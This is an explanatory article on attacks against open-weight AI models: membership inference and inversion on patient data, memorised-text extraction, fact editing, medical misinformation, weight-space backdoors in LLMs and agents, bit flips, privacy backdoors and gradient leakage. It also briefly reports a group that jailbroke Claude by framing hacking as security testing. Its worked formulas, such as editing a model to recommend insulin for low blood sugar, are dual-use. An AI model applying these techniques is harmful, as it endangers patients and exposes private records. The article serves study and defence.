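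Most criminals may not be able to run the best open models on their own hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to TechInformed. At one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes, so just holding them in memory would take about 20 of Nvidia's H200 chips. A criminal can rent or steal the computing power, but this leaves more traces than running a small model at home. A model small enough to run at home will be further behind the frontier than the table suggests.

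### How much open weights add

For fraud, the measured benefit to criminals is small. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models on requests for help with romance scams, impersonating company executives and identity theft. Another model graded the answers on a scale the researchers developed with police and policy experts. Only 5.6% of answers contained material a criminal could use immediately, but the figure was 22.5% for the two open-weight models with their safeguards removed.

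The 5.6% figure includes the two altered models. If each model answered the same number of requests, the other 12 gave usable material about 2.8% of the time, so the altered models were roughly eight times as likely to provide it. But the altered models did so in fewer than a quarter of their answers, and only 10.7% of their answers gave detailed guidance beyond what an ordinary web search would find. The tests covered only written advice, not cloned voices or agents that carry out a fraud, so the results may understate what current systems can do.

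Attackers can also use closed models for hacking. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude, a closed model, to automate most of a hacking campaign against about 30 organisations. The group got Claude to comply by presenting the work as legitimate security testing. Closed weights did not prevent the attack, but Anthropic detected it, closed the accounts and warned the victims. If the group had used its own copy of an open model, no developer would have seen the activity.

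That privacy and the low cost seem to be the main advantages open weights currently give hackers. The most capable closed models are better at hacking, but the released versions of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 already help with much of the work. Attackers who don't need the best model can use an open one for as long as they like, with no account to lose. This fits the British finding that attacks have become cheaper and more persistent but not novel.

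The balance could change as open models improve, because nobody can withdraw one that turns out to be dangerous. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy at West Point describes a pilot test in which almost a third of models' answers gave meaningful help with preparing terrorist acts. According to the article, people can probably remove the safeguards from any open-weight model, which could make a release catastrophically irreversible. That outcome is only a possibility, and an attack takes much more than a helpful answer in a test. But the developer of a closed model can fix such a problem for every user on the day it is discovered.

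When a closed model learns to find a new kind of software flaw, companies and hospitals therefore have perhaps three to seven months to repair their systems before a downloadable model can find it too. The Decoder reports UK AISI's concern that defenders have less time to prepare as the gap between closed and downloadable models narrows. Many hospitals may struggle to make repairs even in seven months, because they often need the manufacturer's approval to change a medical device's software.

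## Recovering patient and customer data from weights

Someone who holds a model's weights may want them mainly for information about the people whose data trained it. Training adjusts the weights slightly for every record, and traces of some records remain. Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. Model inversion reconstructs features of the data, such as the face that a recognition model links to a name. Extraction makes a language model repeat text it memorised word for word.

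Confirming that a person's record was in a model's training data can reveal their diagnosis. If a hospital trained the model only on patients with HIV, everyone in the data has HIV. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) applies the same reasoning to mental health studies and addiction programmes. The attacker must already have the record or something very close to it. A life insurer, for example, might hold an applicant's chest X-ray without knowing that an HIV clinic had used it to train a model.

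### Comparing a record with two groups of models

A model usually has a lower loss on records it trained on than on new ones, so the simplest attack flags every record whose loss is below some threshold. But some records are easy for any model. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, therefore compare a record's loss with the losses to expect if it was or was not in the training data. The attacker trains many surrogate models, half of them with the record and half without, and calculates

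Λ = (likelihood of the target's result if the record was in the data) / (likelihood if it was not)

A Λ far above 1 suggests that the record was in the training data. The researchers convert each loss into log-odds, which roughly follow a bell curve, so the attacker needs only each group's average and spread.

The clinic's screening model has too few weights to store much information about any patient, so suppose the clinic replaces it with a large network. An attacker tests two patients who both have the disease. The log-odds in each group of surrogates have a standard deviation of 1.

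| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Target's probability of disease | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Loss | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| Log-odds | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Average log-odds, surrogates trained with the record | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Average log-odds, surrogates trained without it | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Λ | About 19 | About 1 |

Patient B's low loss is not evidence of membership, because every model predicts B well. The simple attack would still pick B over Patient A, since B's loss is lower. Patient A is an unusual case that models get right mainly when they have trained on it. Unusual records are generally the most exposed, which in medicine could mean the records of patients with rare diseases.

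### Why the false-positive rate must be low

If only one candidate in 100 was in the training data, a likelihood ratio Λ of 19 raises the odds that patient A was a member from 1:99 to 19:99, a probability of 16%. The probability would be 95% if half the candidates were members.

Average accuracy does not reveal this problem. Carlini and colleagues tested attacks on a model trained on half of CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday photographs. The simple loss attack was right 59.4% of the time, but when its threshold was set to wrongly flag only 0.1% of non-members, it found 0.0% of the members. It was mostly good at recognising photographs that had not been in the training data. At the same false-positive rate, the comparison with surrogates found 8.4% of the members, although its overall accuracy was only slightly better, at 63.8%.

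The share of flagged people who really are members is

precision = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of candidates who were in the training data, T is the share of members the attack finds (the true-positive rate) and F is the share of non-members it wrongly flags (the false-positive rate). Suppose an insurer tests 10,000 applicants, 100 of whom were in an addiction clinic's training data. An attack with T = 42% and F = 5% flags 42 members and 495 other people, so it is right about 8% of the time. One with T = 8.4% and F = 0.1% flags about 8 members and 10 others, and is right 46% of the time. The second attack finds far fewer members but gives the insurer much better reason to believe each result.

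Jebreel and colleagues recalculated published results on the assumption that one candidate record in ten was in the training data. Precision was at least 95% in only 16 of 61 combinations of attack and dataset. Most of the tests in their review that gave enough information to judge overfitting used overfitted models, which do much better on their training data than on new data and are therefore easier to attack. No attack they reviewed was both reliable and light on computation against an accurate model that had not overfitted, and they conclude that membership inference is a weak threat.

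Parts of their argument are less convincing for medicine. They point out that several people may share the details an attacker knows, so each can deny being in the training data. That is true of age and postcode but hardly of a retinal photograph. They also say the attack by Carlini and colleagues takes too much computation because it needs dozens of extra models, but each CIFAR-10 model took six minutes to train, so 256 of them take about a day. The attack identified 33.2% of the training-set patients in a Texas hospital dataset at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At those rates, even if only one in ten of the patients tested were in the training data, 97% of those the attack flagged would be. However, Carlini and colleagues consider that dataset too simple to support general conclusions.

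### What the weights add

The surrogate attack needs only the target's probabilities, so it works with black-box access. White-box access adds the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. *White-box Membership Inference Attacks against Diffusion Models* (2023) points out that this gradient can differ between two records with the same loss. In the clinic's original screening model, patients with the measurements (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.5, 0, 0) both have a score of 0.5, so their losses are identical if both have the disease. But training on the first patient would change all three weights, while training on the second would change only the first weight and the offset. An attacker who can see the gradients can look for these differences.

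For years the evidence suggested that this extra information helped attackers little. *White-box vs Black-box* (2019) proves that, under certain assumptions, the best possible test depends only on the loss. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) found that white-box access raised attack accuracy by 0.5 percentage points on Texas patient data and 5.8 points on shopper data. Carlini and colleagues found that the size of a record's gradient added nothing at low false-positive rates.

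Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, dispute the proof. The proof assumes that the likelihood of training ending at a particular set of weights depends only on the training loss, which they argue is false for the usual training method. They calculate that the best test requires the weights. But their own derivation assumes that removing one record barely changes the shape of the loss around the final weights, and they tested the resulting attack only in simple settings.

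More practically, an attacker who has the weights needs to know less about how the developer trained the model. *ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2025) uses a theoretical result that a trained network's weights are roughly a weighted sum of gradients from its training records. The attacker calculates a gradient for every candidate record and searches for the weighted sum that best reproduces the network's weights. Records that contribute a lot to the sum were probably in the training data.

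| Members of CINIC-10 found at a false-positive rate of 0.01% | Attacker knows the training set-up | Attacker does not |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate attack (black-box) | 7.59% | 2.27% |
| ImpMIA (white-box) | 3.67% | 5.32% |

The surrogate attack does better when the attacker can imitate the target's training, and worse when the attacker has to guess the settings, the source of the data and the share of members. People who download or steal a model will often have to guess these. However, ImpMIA works best when the candidates include most of the training data. It might suit someone who has obtained a hospital's whole archive and wants to know which patients were in a particular study, but not someone with a single X-ray.

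*LeakBoost* (Taub, Grabovski and colleagues, February 2026) produced larger gains, but only on some models. The method adjusts random noise until it activates the model's inner layers in the same way as the candidate image, then applies an existing gradient-based test to this new image instead of the original. On CIFAR-10, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the share of members found rose from about 1%, no better than guessing, to 11.8% for a small vision transformer and 20.15% for AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. It rose only to 2.24% for DenseNet, and ResNet-18 showed no gain. The DenseNet and ResNet-18 results matter more for hospitals because medical imaging research commonly uses these two families of network.

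Taub and colleagues compared LeakBoost only with other white-box attacks, so the results don't show that it beats a good black-box attack. They also chose its settings using 2,000 images they knew were in the training data and 2,000 they knew were not. A real attacker would rarely have such a list, and would have to tune the attack on a surrogate model.

With language models, the advantage of white-box access is also uncertain. *G-Drift MIA* (2026), which proposes a new gradient-based attack, says that existing white-box attacks often achieve only modest accuracy. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025), an attack that used only generated text did about 95% as well on LLaMA models as methods described as white-box, though researchers sometimes use that term for methods that need only the model's probabilities. Keeping the weights secret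 doesn't prevent membership inference either. In *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) used only the text returned by GPT-5-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude-4.5-Haiku, and identified 42% of members on average at a false-positive rate of 5%. The first attack in the insurer example had the same rates, and 92% of the people it flagged were false positives.

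### Model inversion, from genes to faces

Inversion can reveal a fact about a patient even if the model has memorised nothing. Suppose an attacker knows a patient's first two measurements, 0.6 and 0.4, and that the screening model gave a probability of 0.62. That probability corresponds to a score of 0.5, so 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.5x₃ − 0.5 = 0.5, and the third measurement is 0.4. If that measurement is a genetic test result, the attacker has learned it.

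Matthew Fredrikson and colleagues introduced model inversion in 2014 with a study of this kind. They attacked a model that calculates doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, from a patient's genes and background. In a laboratory demonstration on research data, they showed that someone with the model and some information about a patient could predict the patient's genetic markers. The screening-model calculation also works for patients who were not in the training data, so an attack like this mainly exploits what a model has learned about patients in general.

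Inverting an image model comes closer to recovering the training data. The attacker uses the target model's gradients to adjust the input of an image generator until the target assigns a high probability to a chosen class for the generated image. In a face-recognition model each class is one person, so the result may be a recognisable portrait. A model that sorts X-rays into healthy and diseased has no class for an individual patient, so the same attack would probably produce something like a typical diseased lung.

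Developers have designed defences against these attacks, but many are weaker than they look. In October 2026, in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer used white-box access to test 13 models, most of which had a defence. They changed the standard attack in two simple ways, using a different measure of error and steps ten times as large. The table gives the share of reconstructed faces that a separate classifier matched to the right person, for one network design and a public collection of photographs.

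| Defence | Standard attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% |

NegLS weakens the gradients that the standard attack follows, so the attack stalls even though the information is still in the weights. Across the defences and training methods, models trained on this collection leaked 1.16 to 6.59 times as much as the standard attack had indicated.

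The researchers also found that models which better resist adversarial examples tend to leak more recognisable faces. Adversarial training steers a model away from faint patterns, so its gradients lead the generator towards a realistic likeness. An earlier study had found a fit of 0.952 between robustness and leakage, where 1 is perfect, but it covered only three defences. On the wider set of models, the fit was 0.317 under the standard attack. It rose to 0.740 when Smith and colleagues used the adapted attacks and had an adversarially trained classifier judge the faces.

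The measured recognition rate depended heavily on the classifier used. For one adversarially trained model, the ordinary classifier recognised 43.0% of the reconstructions, while the adversarially trained one recognised 90.1% of the same pictures. Neither figure measures whether a person would recognise the faces, and the link between adversarial training and easier reconstruction is a correlation among face models. Still, a hospital that uses adversarial training to protect its diagnoses could plausibly make it easier to reconstruct the images used to train its model.

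### Models trained on health records

Health records are harder to test for leaks than photographs because a good model should be able to guess much of what comes next without having memorised it. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, studied EHRMamba2, which continues a patient's history as a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drugs and tests. It was trained on MIMIC-IV, a research collection of de-identified hospital records. Using only prompts, the researchers removed any codes for a sensitive condition from a patient's prompt, generated many continuations, and flagged the patient if more than 30% of the continuations contained the condition.

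When the prompt gave only basic details such as age, the model flagged nobody. With the first 50 codes of each history, it flagged 202 patients for mental health conditions and was correct for 72% of them, though it found only 11% of those who had such a condition. Most of this could be ordinary medical inference. One prompt included a very low count of CD8 immune cells, which might also have led a doctor to suspect HIV. In a more worrying case, the prompt described a 48-year-old who came to the emergency department with a history of falls and soon went home, and 31% of the continuations included alcohol abuse. A separate membership test found no statistically significant difference between patients inside and outside the training data.

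Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, separated memorisation from inference more clearly. They trained a similar kind of model on 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients and compared its predictions for them with its predictions for other patients. When given just enough of a patient's history to identify them uniquely, the model predicted depression in 16.4% of continuations for patients with depression in the training data and 16.8% for those outside it. Training on a patient's record therefore did not make the model more likely to reveal their depression in this test.

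The researchers also trained a version in which each history ended with a random label, A or B. Medical knowledge can't help predict a random label, so any success must come from memorisation. The AUROC was 0.549 for patients in the training data and 0.500, the score for guessing, for other patients. The model had memorised something about its training patients as a group, but far too little to tell an attacker much about any one of them. When the researchers deliberately overfitted a model to 1,000 patients, it reproduced the labels almost perfectly, which shows that the test can detect strong memorisation.

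Language models fine-tuned on doctors' notes leak much more. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System without removing identifying details. When given the opening words of each record, the model reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected information across its 10,000 answers: 2,212 dates and ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Manual checks of 200 answers that overlapped noticeably with the originals found 98 further sensitive details, such as drug use and family relationships, and 30 identifying details that an automatic detection tool had missed.

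These are the most serious findings about patients' data, but 3,192 is not the number of patients exposed, because one record can contain several dates and the researchers' example of a leaked name is the doctor who signed a report. An attacker would also need the beginning of a record to get the rest. With 50 tokens of a record as the prompt, 2.29% of answers contained at least 30 consecutive tokens from the original. With 500 tokens the figure was 28.17%, but the model scored 7.24% on the same test before it was trained on any of the records, presumably because hospital notes repeat many standard phrases.

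The difference between the two kinds of model is probably due partly to how many weights each had available to memorise its training data. Stibbe and colleagues' main model has 49.5 million weights, or about 220 for each patient. The Yale model has about 800,000 for each record, and the deliberately overfitted model has about 50,000. These ratios are only a rough guide, because the Yale model had already used its weights to learn language. But they suggest that a hospital takes a greater risk by fine-tuning a large open-weight model on a few thousand notes than by training a small one on a whole region's records.

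Stopping the training early would not have solved the problem. In a second fine-tuned model, memorisation rose substantially by the third or fourth pass through the records, while its diagnoses kept improving until the seventh. Later fine-tuning doesn't reliably erase memorised text either. Meditron, an open-weight medical model, retained most of the passages it had memorised from clinical guidelines after researchers fine-tuned it on exam questions. None of these three studies used gradients to search the weights, so an attacker with white-box access might recover more.

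### Customer data and other business text

Extraction of training data from open-weight language models is well established. In 2020 a team led by Nicholas Carlini generated a large amount of text with GPT-2 and used membership inference to pick out the passages most likely to be memorised. They confirmed more than 600, some of which contained people's names, telephone numbers and email addresses from public web pages. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from several open-weight models, including Pythia and LLaMA. For about $200, they also extracted more than 10,000 memorised passages from ChatGPT, whose weights are not public.

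An attacker with the weights can measure memorisation without waiting for the model to produce a passage. In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues calculated the probability that open-weight models would reproduce excerpts from books. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter novel well enough to reproduce 50-token excerpts at least half the time. That figure may not carry over to customer data, because the novel is widely copied and quoted online, whereas a customer's complaint may appear in a company's data only once.

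Removing repeated text from training data reduces memorisation, but standard methods for doing so leave slightly altered copies in place, as Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) found in *The mosaic memory of large language models*. They also found that such a copy can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact one. Companies' invoices, contracts and support emails contain many such copies. The repeated text is mostly the template, so a model may memorise the standard wording and not the customer's details. A long email thread that quotes the same account number in every reply would be a greater risk.

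General-purpose models also learn from personal information on the web. According to Zingg and colleagues, the available methods for removing that information, or for stopping models from repeating it, are imperfect. The Yale experiment is probably the closest guide for a company that fine-tunes a model on customers' emails. None of these studies extracted private customer records from a company's weights, so for now the threat to customers is inferred from similar models.

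### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the trained model. A training procedure M has this property if

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

for every two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and every set S of possible results. P is the probability over the random choices made in training. Here ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, not the limit on changes to an image, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases in which the limit fails. To achieve this, developers usually cap the size of each record's gradient during training and add random noise before changing the weights.

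Differential privacy covers the weights themselves, so its guarantee holds even against an attacker with white-box access. It also limits membership inference, because the true-positive rate cannot exceed e^ε times the false-positive rate, plus δ. With ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no attack can find more than about 0.27% of members. With ε = 8, a common choice in research, e^ε is about 2,981, so the limit exceeds 100% and does not rule out an attack that finds every member. Real attacks usually find far fewer members than the limit allows, but this is not guaranteed.

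The noise reduces accuracy. In 2022 Soham De and colleagues at DeepMind reached 81.4% on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8 and no outside data, while ordinary models exceed 95%. Larger datasets reduce this loss because the noise matters less when each training step averages over more records. Soroosh Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained a model on more than 190,000 chest X-rays, and using an ε of about 8 lowered its AUROC from roughly 0.90 to 0.87.

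Small losses in performance can still harm patients. Fredrikson and colleagues added differential privacy to models that set warfarin doses, then tested the models in simulated clinical trials. Privacy budgets strict enough to stop their inversion attack also raised the simulated patients' risk of stroke, bleeding and death. Jebreel and colleagues argue that even a 1% fall in performance can be serious in healthcare, and that the weak threat from membership inference doesn't justify it. That seems reasonable for a small model trained on many patients and kept inside a hospital, but the argument is much weaker for a language model that was trained on unedited notes and whose weights the hospital plans to share.

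### Known cases outside research

There is no widely known case of anyone outside research recovering patient data from the weights of a deployed model, though an attack on a private copy could go unnoticed. Stealing the records directly is usually easier and yields far more data. Intruders took driving licences and chat transcripts this way through Fireworks. Weights become the more attractive target when a hospital guards its records well but shares its model with other hospitals or publishes it. They also become more attractive when someone has tampered with a model beforehand so that it stores the records it later trains on.

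## Altering weights and passing on the changed model

An attacker with write access to a model's weights can change its output for some people and not for others. Suppose the attacker lowers the first weight of the clinic's screening model from 2 to 1. The score for the patient with the measurements (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) falls from 0.5 to 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.1. The probability falls from 0.62 to 0.48, so the clinic no longer flags the patient. Patients whose first measurement is zero get the same score as before, so testing the model only on them would not reveal the change.

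The clinic could find this change with a few more test patients. But nobody can test every question a language model might receive, so an attacker can hide a change where the owner is unlikely to test. The attacker can edit a stored fact, so that everyone who asks about it gets a false answer, or plant a backdoor, which changes the model's output only when an input contains the trigger. An attacker can also flip bits in the computer's memory, which alters the running model but not the saved file.

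### Editing a stored fact

Some of a transformer's layers work in pairs, a little like a reference book. The first layer turns the subject of a sentence into a list of numbers called a key. The second turns the key into a second list, called a value, which influences the words that follow. Suppose a toy model's key for insulin is (1, 0) and its key for aspirin is (0, 1), and the three numbers in each value stand for high blood sugar, low blood sugar and pain. The second layer correctly turns insulin's key into (1, 0, 0), for high blood sugar, and aspirin's into (0, 0, 1), for pain.

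An attacker who wants the model to recommend insulin for low blood sugar, which could kill a patient, can calculate the necessary change directly:

W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

W is the second layer's grid of weights, and W′ is the altered grid. Wk is the value the layer produces for insulin's key, k, before the change, and v* is the value the attacker wants, (0, 1, 0). kᵀ is the key written as a row, and kᵀk is the sum of the squares of its numbers. The formula replaces insulin's value and leaves aspirin's unchanged.

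Keys in a real model overlap. The edit would also change the output for a drug with the key (0.6, 0.8) from (0.6, 0, 0.8) to (0, 0.6, 0.8), making that answer wrong too. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, therefore adjusts the formula to change the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

In a July 2023 demonstration called PoisonGPT, the French start-up Mithril Security used ROME to make GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, name Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. The edited model's accuracy on a standard test differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points. Mithril uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name that left one letter out of EleutherAI, the group that had made GPT-J. The demonstration was also good publicity for Mithril, which was developing a tool for tracing where models come from.

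### False facts in medical models

In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of edit to plant false medical facts in four open-weight models with 6 to 8 billion weights, including the medical model Meditron. They tested 1,025 false statements. Each edit changed one grid of weights, which made up about 1.1% of the model's total. In GPT-J, that grid has 16,384 × 4,096 entries, or about 67 million.

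The edited models became much more likely to complete a sentence with the false fact, even when the researchers rephrased it. An earlier version of the study, *Medical Foundation Models are Susceptible to Targeted Misinformation Attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2023), gives figures for GPT-J and a slightly different set of 1,038 facts. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

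| GPT-J | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| False statement more likely than the true one | 2.4% | 99.7% |
| The same test, averaged over rephrased prompts | 3.9% | 95.0% |
| Perplexity | 7.82 | 7.82 |

Han and colleagues take the unchanged perplexity as evidence that such attacks are hard to detect. The result does show that the edits left the models' general ability intact, but perplexity is an insensitive test for these edits, because one false claim about insulin hardly affects an average over general text. The edits did affect related answers. After the researchers planted the claim that aspirin treats cancer, the model wrote more often about genes, cells and chemotherapy. This could make the false claim more convincing, but it also gives a hospital more chances to notice it.

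The researchers also wrote 1,048 false statements linked to questions from the US medical licensing exam. A Llama 3 model edited with these statements gave a different answer from the original model 36.0% of the time. The share of answers that became wrong may be lower, because some of the original answers may have been wrong already. The same method also weakened the model's refusals.

All four models date from 2024 or earlier. In tests published in May 2026, Li and colleagues found that weight-editing attacks that worked on earlier models had less effect on modern open ones. The medical results are therefore better evidence about the small, older models some hospitals still run than about current models.

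An attacker without access to the weights can also produce a dangerous medical model by putting false information in training data. Alber and colleagues simulated this by adding false medical information to a popular training dataset. Even a small amount could produce a harmful model, according to PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). Poisoned data can affect every model trained on it, but the attacker has to act before training and can't be sure what a model will learn. Someone who edits weights can instead change a particular fact in a finished model and check the result before passing on the file.

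Han and colleagues report that their edits worked better than data poisoning. However, they did the poisoning by fine-tuning part of a finished model on the false statements, so the comparison is weak evidence about the attack Alber and colleagues studied.

### Backdoors written into open weights

A backdoor relies on some part of the model that stays inactive until the trigger appears. Suppose an attacker adds one term to the screening model's score:

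−50 × ReLU(x₂ + x₃ − 1.9)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the term has no effect unless the second and third measurements add up to more than 1.9. Few real patients would have such high values for both. The original model gives a patient with the measurements (1, 1, 1) a score of 1 and a probability of 0.73. With the extra term, the score falls to −4 and the probability to 0.02. Anyone who knows the trigger can avoid a flag by submitting high values for those two measurements, while almost everyone else gets the usual answer. In a large network, the attacker can use existing parts of the model instead of adding a term.

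*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, November 2026) describes attempts to write backdoors directly into 18 open-weight models, the largest with 31 billion weights. A program used gradients to find the weights with the most influence on a chosen output, changed them slightly and repeated the process. The usual aim was to make the model produce one harmless word after a trigger.

The program took 332 seconds on Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.8 billion weights, and changed about 5,600 of them, or 0.0002%. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's most likely next token always matched the original's. Eight prompts are too few to show that the two models would behave alike in daily use.

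The backdoor worked in eight of the 18 models at the standard settings, and in three more with larger changes or a different trigger. In the other seven, it failed or the test was incomplete, but Tanveer warns that this does not show those models are immune. Most of the successful backdoors also seem to have been easier to notice than Phi-2's. Tanveer compared three of the successfully backdoored models with their originals, and only Phi-2's ordinary predictions were almost unchanged. Phi-4-mini's perplexity on the test prompts rose from 33 to nearly 10,900, so anyone who used the altered model would soon notice a problem.

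A backdoor could do more harm in an AI agent, because an agent can run programs or send messages. Tanveer tried to make ten models write a complete request for such an action and succeeded with three. The software around an agent can still reject a request, and the study did not show that any agent would have carried one out.

Detection worked best when Tanveer had a clean original to compare with the suspect model. The altered rows in Phi-2 stood out, with one changing by 226 standard deviations more than the average row. But the comparison also flagged harmless fine-tuning, so it can't distinguish tampering from legitimate training.

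Tanveer also built a scanner that doesn't need a clean copy. It tries rare tokens as possible triggers and examines what the model writes.

| Models scanned | Rated "backdoored" | Rated "suspicious" | Rated "clean" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 with backdoors | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 without | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The scanner labelled every clean model as suspicious, though none as definitely backdoored. A company relying on it would have to investigate 18 suspicious models to find the one remaining backdoor. Tanveer had also refined the scanner's rules on some of the models used to test it, so it might do worse on new ones.

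The scanner gives its strongest rating only when the output looks like an attempt to take an action, such as running a program. It rated a GPT-2 model altered by a method similar to ROME as only suspicious, the same rating it gave all the clean models. It would probably also give that rating to a medical model that recommended a fatal dose.

Some results favour defenders. Rounding the weights to four bits, which many people do to save memory, disabled every backdoor Tanveer tested it on. None of the nine attempts to build a backdoor that would evade the comparison tools produced the chosen output. An attacker who planned for rounding, or worked longer on evading the tools, might do better.

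### Flipping bits in memory

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge. Reading one row of cells repeatedly and rapidly can disturb the charges in neighbouring rows and flip some of their bits, an effect called Rowhammer. An attacker has to run a program on the same machine as the model, as another customer of a shared server might.

The damage depends on which bit flips. Computers often store a weight as 32 bits, with one for the sign, eight for the exponent (which sets the power of two) and 23 for the finer digits. The example patient's score is normally 0.5.

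| Weight | Bit that flips | New weight | Patient's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2 | Last of the finer digits | 2.0000002 | 0.5 |
| First, 2 | Highest bit of the exponent | 0 | −0.7 |
| First, 2 | Sign | −2 | −1.9 |
| Third, 0.5 | Highest bit of the exponent | About 1.7 × 10³⁸ | About 6.8 × 10³⁷ |

Lowering the first weight from 2 to exactly 1 would take eight bit flips, because the two numbers differ in every exponent bit. Bit flips are therefore better suited to breaking a model than to planting a particular false fact, although researchers have also used them to create backdoors.

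In 2019 Adnan Siraj Rakin and colleagues used gradients to choose which bits to flip in an image-recognition network. Flipping 13 of its 93 million bits lowered its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, while flipping 100 random bits lowered it by less than one percentage point. An attacker who knows the weights can therefore do far more damage with far fewer flips. In 2025 researchers at the University of Toronto flipped bits in the memory of an Nvidia graphics card, and a single flip ruined a model's accuracy.

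Both were laboratory demonstrations. Nvidia responded to the second by advising customers to turn on error correction, which stores extra bits so that the hardware can repair a flipped bit. A hospital would also quickly notice a model that got almost everything wrong, so the attack would more plausibly interrupt the service than cause a series of hidden misdiagnoses.

### Models that store what they later learn

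Tampering can also expose data that the attacker has never seen. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) altered models so that fine-tuning by someone else would store individual records in the weights. They used "data traps", which are ReLU units that each stay off for nearly every record. When a record switches a unit on, training adds a multiple of that record to the unit's weights and adds the multiplier itself to the unit's offset.

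Suppose the patient's record is (0.6, 0.4, 0.4), and training changes the trap's weights by (−6, −4, −4) and its offset by −10. An attacker who sees the fine-tuned weights can calculate these changes because they set the original values. Dividing the weight changes by the offset change gives the patient's record. The large negative changes also keep the trap switched off from then on, so later records can't overwrite the stored one.

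In laboratory tests, Feng and Tramèr reconstructed dozens of training examples from transformers for images and text. They needed white-box access to the fine-tuned model, which an attacker would have if a hospital published it. With only black-box access, they could still tell with 100% accuracy whether a record was in the training data, and recover whole records from simpler models.

The traps also weaken the case for accepting a high ε in differential privacy. Ordinary attacks extract much less information than ε allows, but Feng and Tramèr's attack came close to the limit, so a value of ε that seems safe for an unaltered model may not be safe for a tampered one.

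A different paper with the same main title, by Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), describes a way to strengthen membership inference. The attacker makes a language model memorise certain records and then releases it. When a hospital fine-tunes the model, the training reinforces the memory of any of those records that are in the hospital's data, while the memory of the others tends to fade. On hospital records from MIMIC-IV, this raised the share of members found from 2.4% to 93.3% at a false-positive rate of 1%. In the example of the insurer with 10,000 applicants, the attack would flag 93 of the 100 members and 99 other people. About half of those flagged would be members, compared with 2% without the tampering.

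The insurer would need the applicants' records before releasing the model, and the researchers used a small model with 125 million weights. But a hospital might well choose the tampered version because it would look like the better model. Before fine-tuning, its loss on the hospital data was 1.42, compared with 5.01 for the original.

The attacker does not always need to know any of the data. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to repeat questions from their training data when given a secret instruction. The models still did this after the researchers, acting as a customer, fine-tuned them on 5,000 new examples. The researchers then recovered up to 76.3% of the new questions word for word using only black-box access, or 94.9% if they knew how the questions began.

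One of the two test collections included questions about finance, so the result is relevant to a bank that fine-tunes a model on customers' enquiries. The attack depends on a common default setting that trains the model to predict the questions as well as the answers. A company that trained its model to predict only the answers would probably reveal far fewer questions.

### MineGrad

Hospitals in federated training can send gradients to a central server. They can reduce the work by freezing the main model and training only small added matrices of weights, a method called LoRA. The server then also receives far fewer gradients, which some researchers hoped would protect the data.

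A gradient normally mixes information from all the words in a text. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) showed that a malicious server can overcome this by sending participants a tampered model and tampered LoRA matrices, which make one word dominate each column of the gradient. The tampering attaches two markers with a size of about 100 to the target word, while ordinary word values lie between −1 and 1. The calculation multiplies the two values in those positions, giving the target word a weight of about 10,000 and any other word a weight of about 1 at most. The column is then almost a copy of the target word, and other columns reveal other words.

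The server recovered the wording of 16-token texts perfectly or almost perfectly on three of four models. Mixing more texts into each gradient gave some protection. The server recovered at least 97.8% of tokens from batches of eight texts, but only 42% to 52% from batches of 64. It also produced close reconstructions of small photographs.

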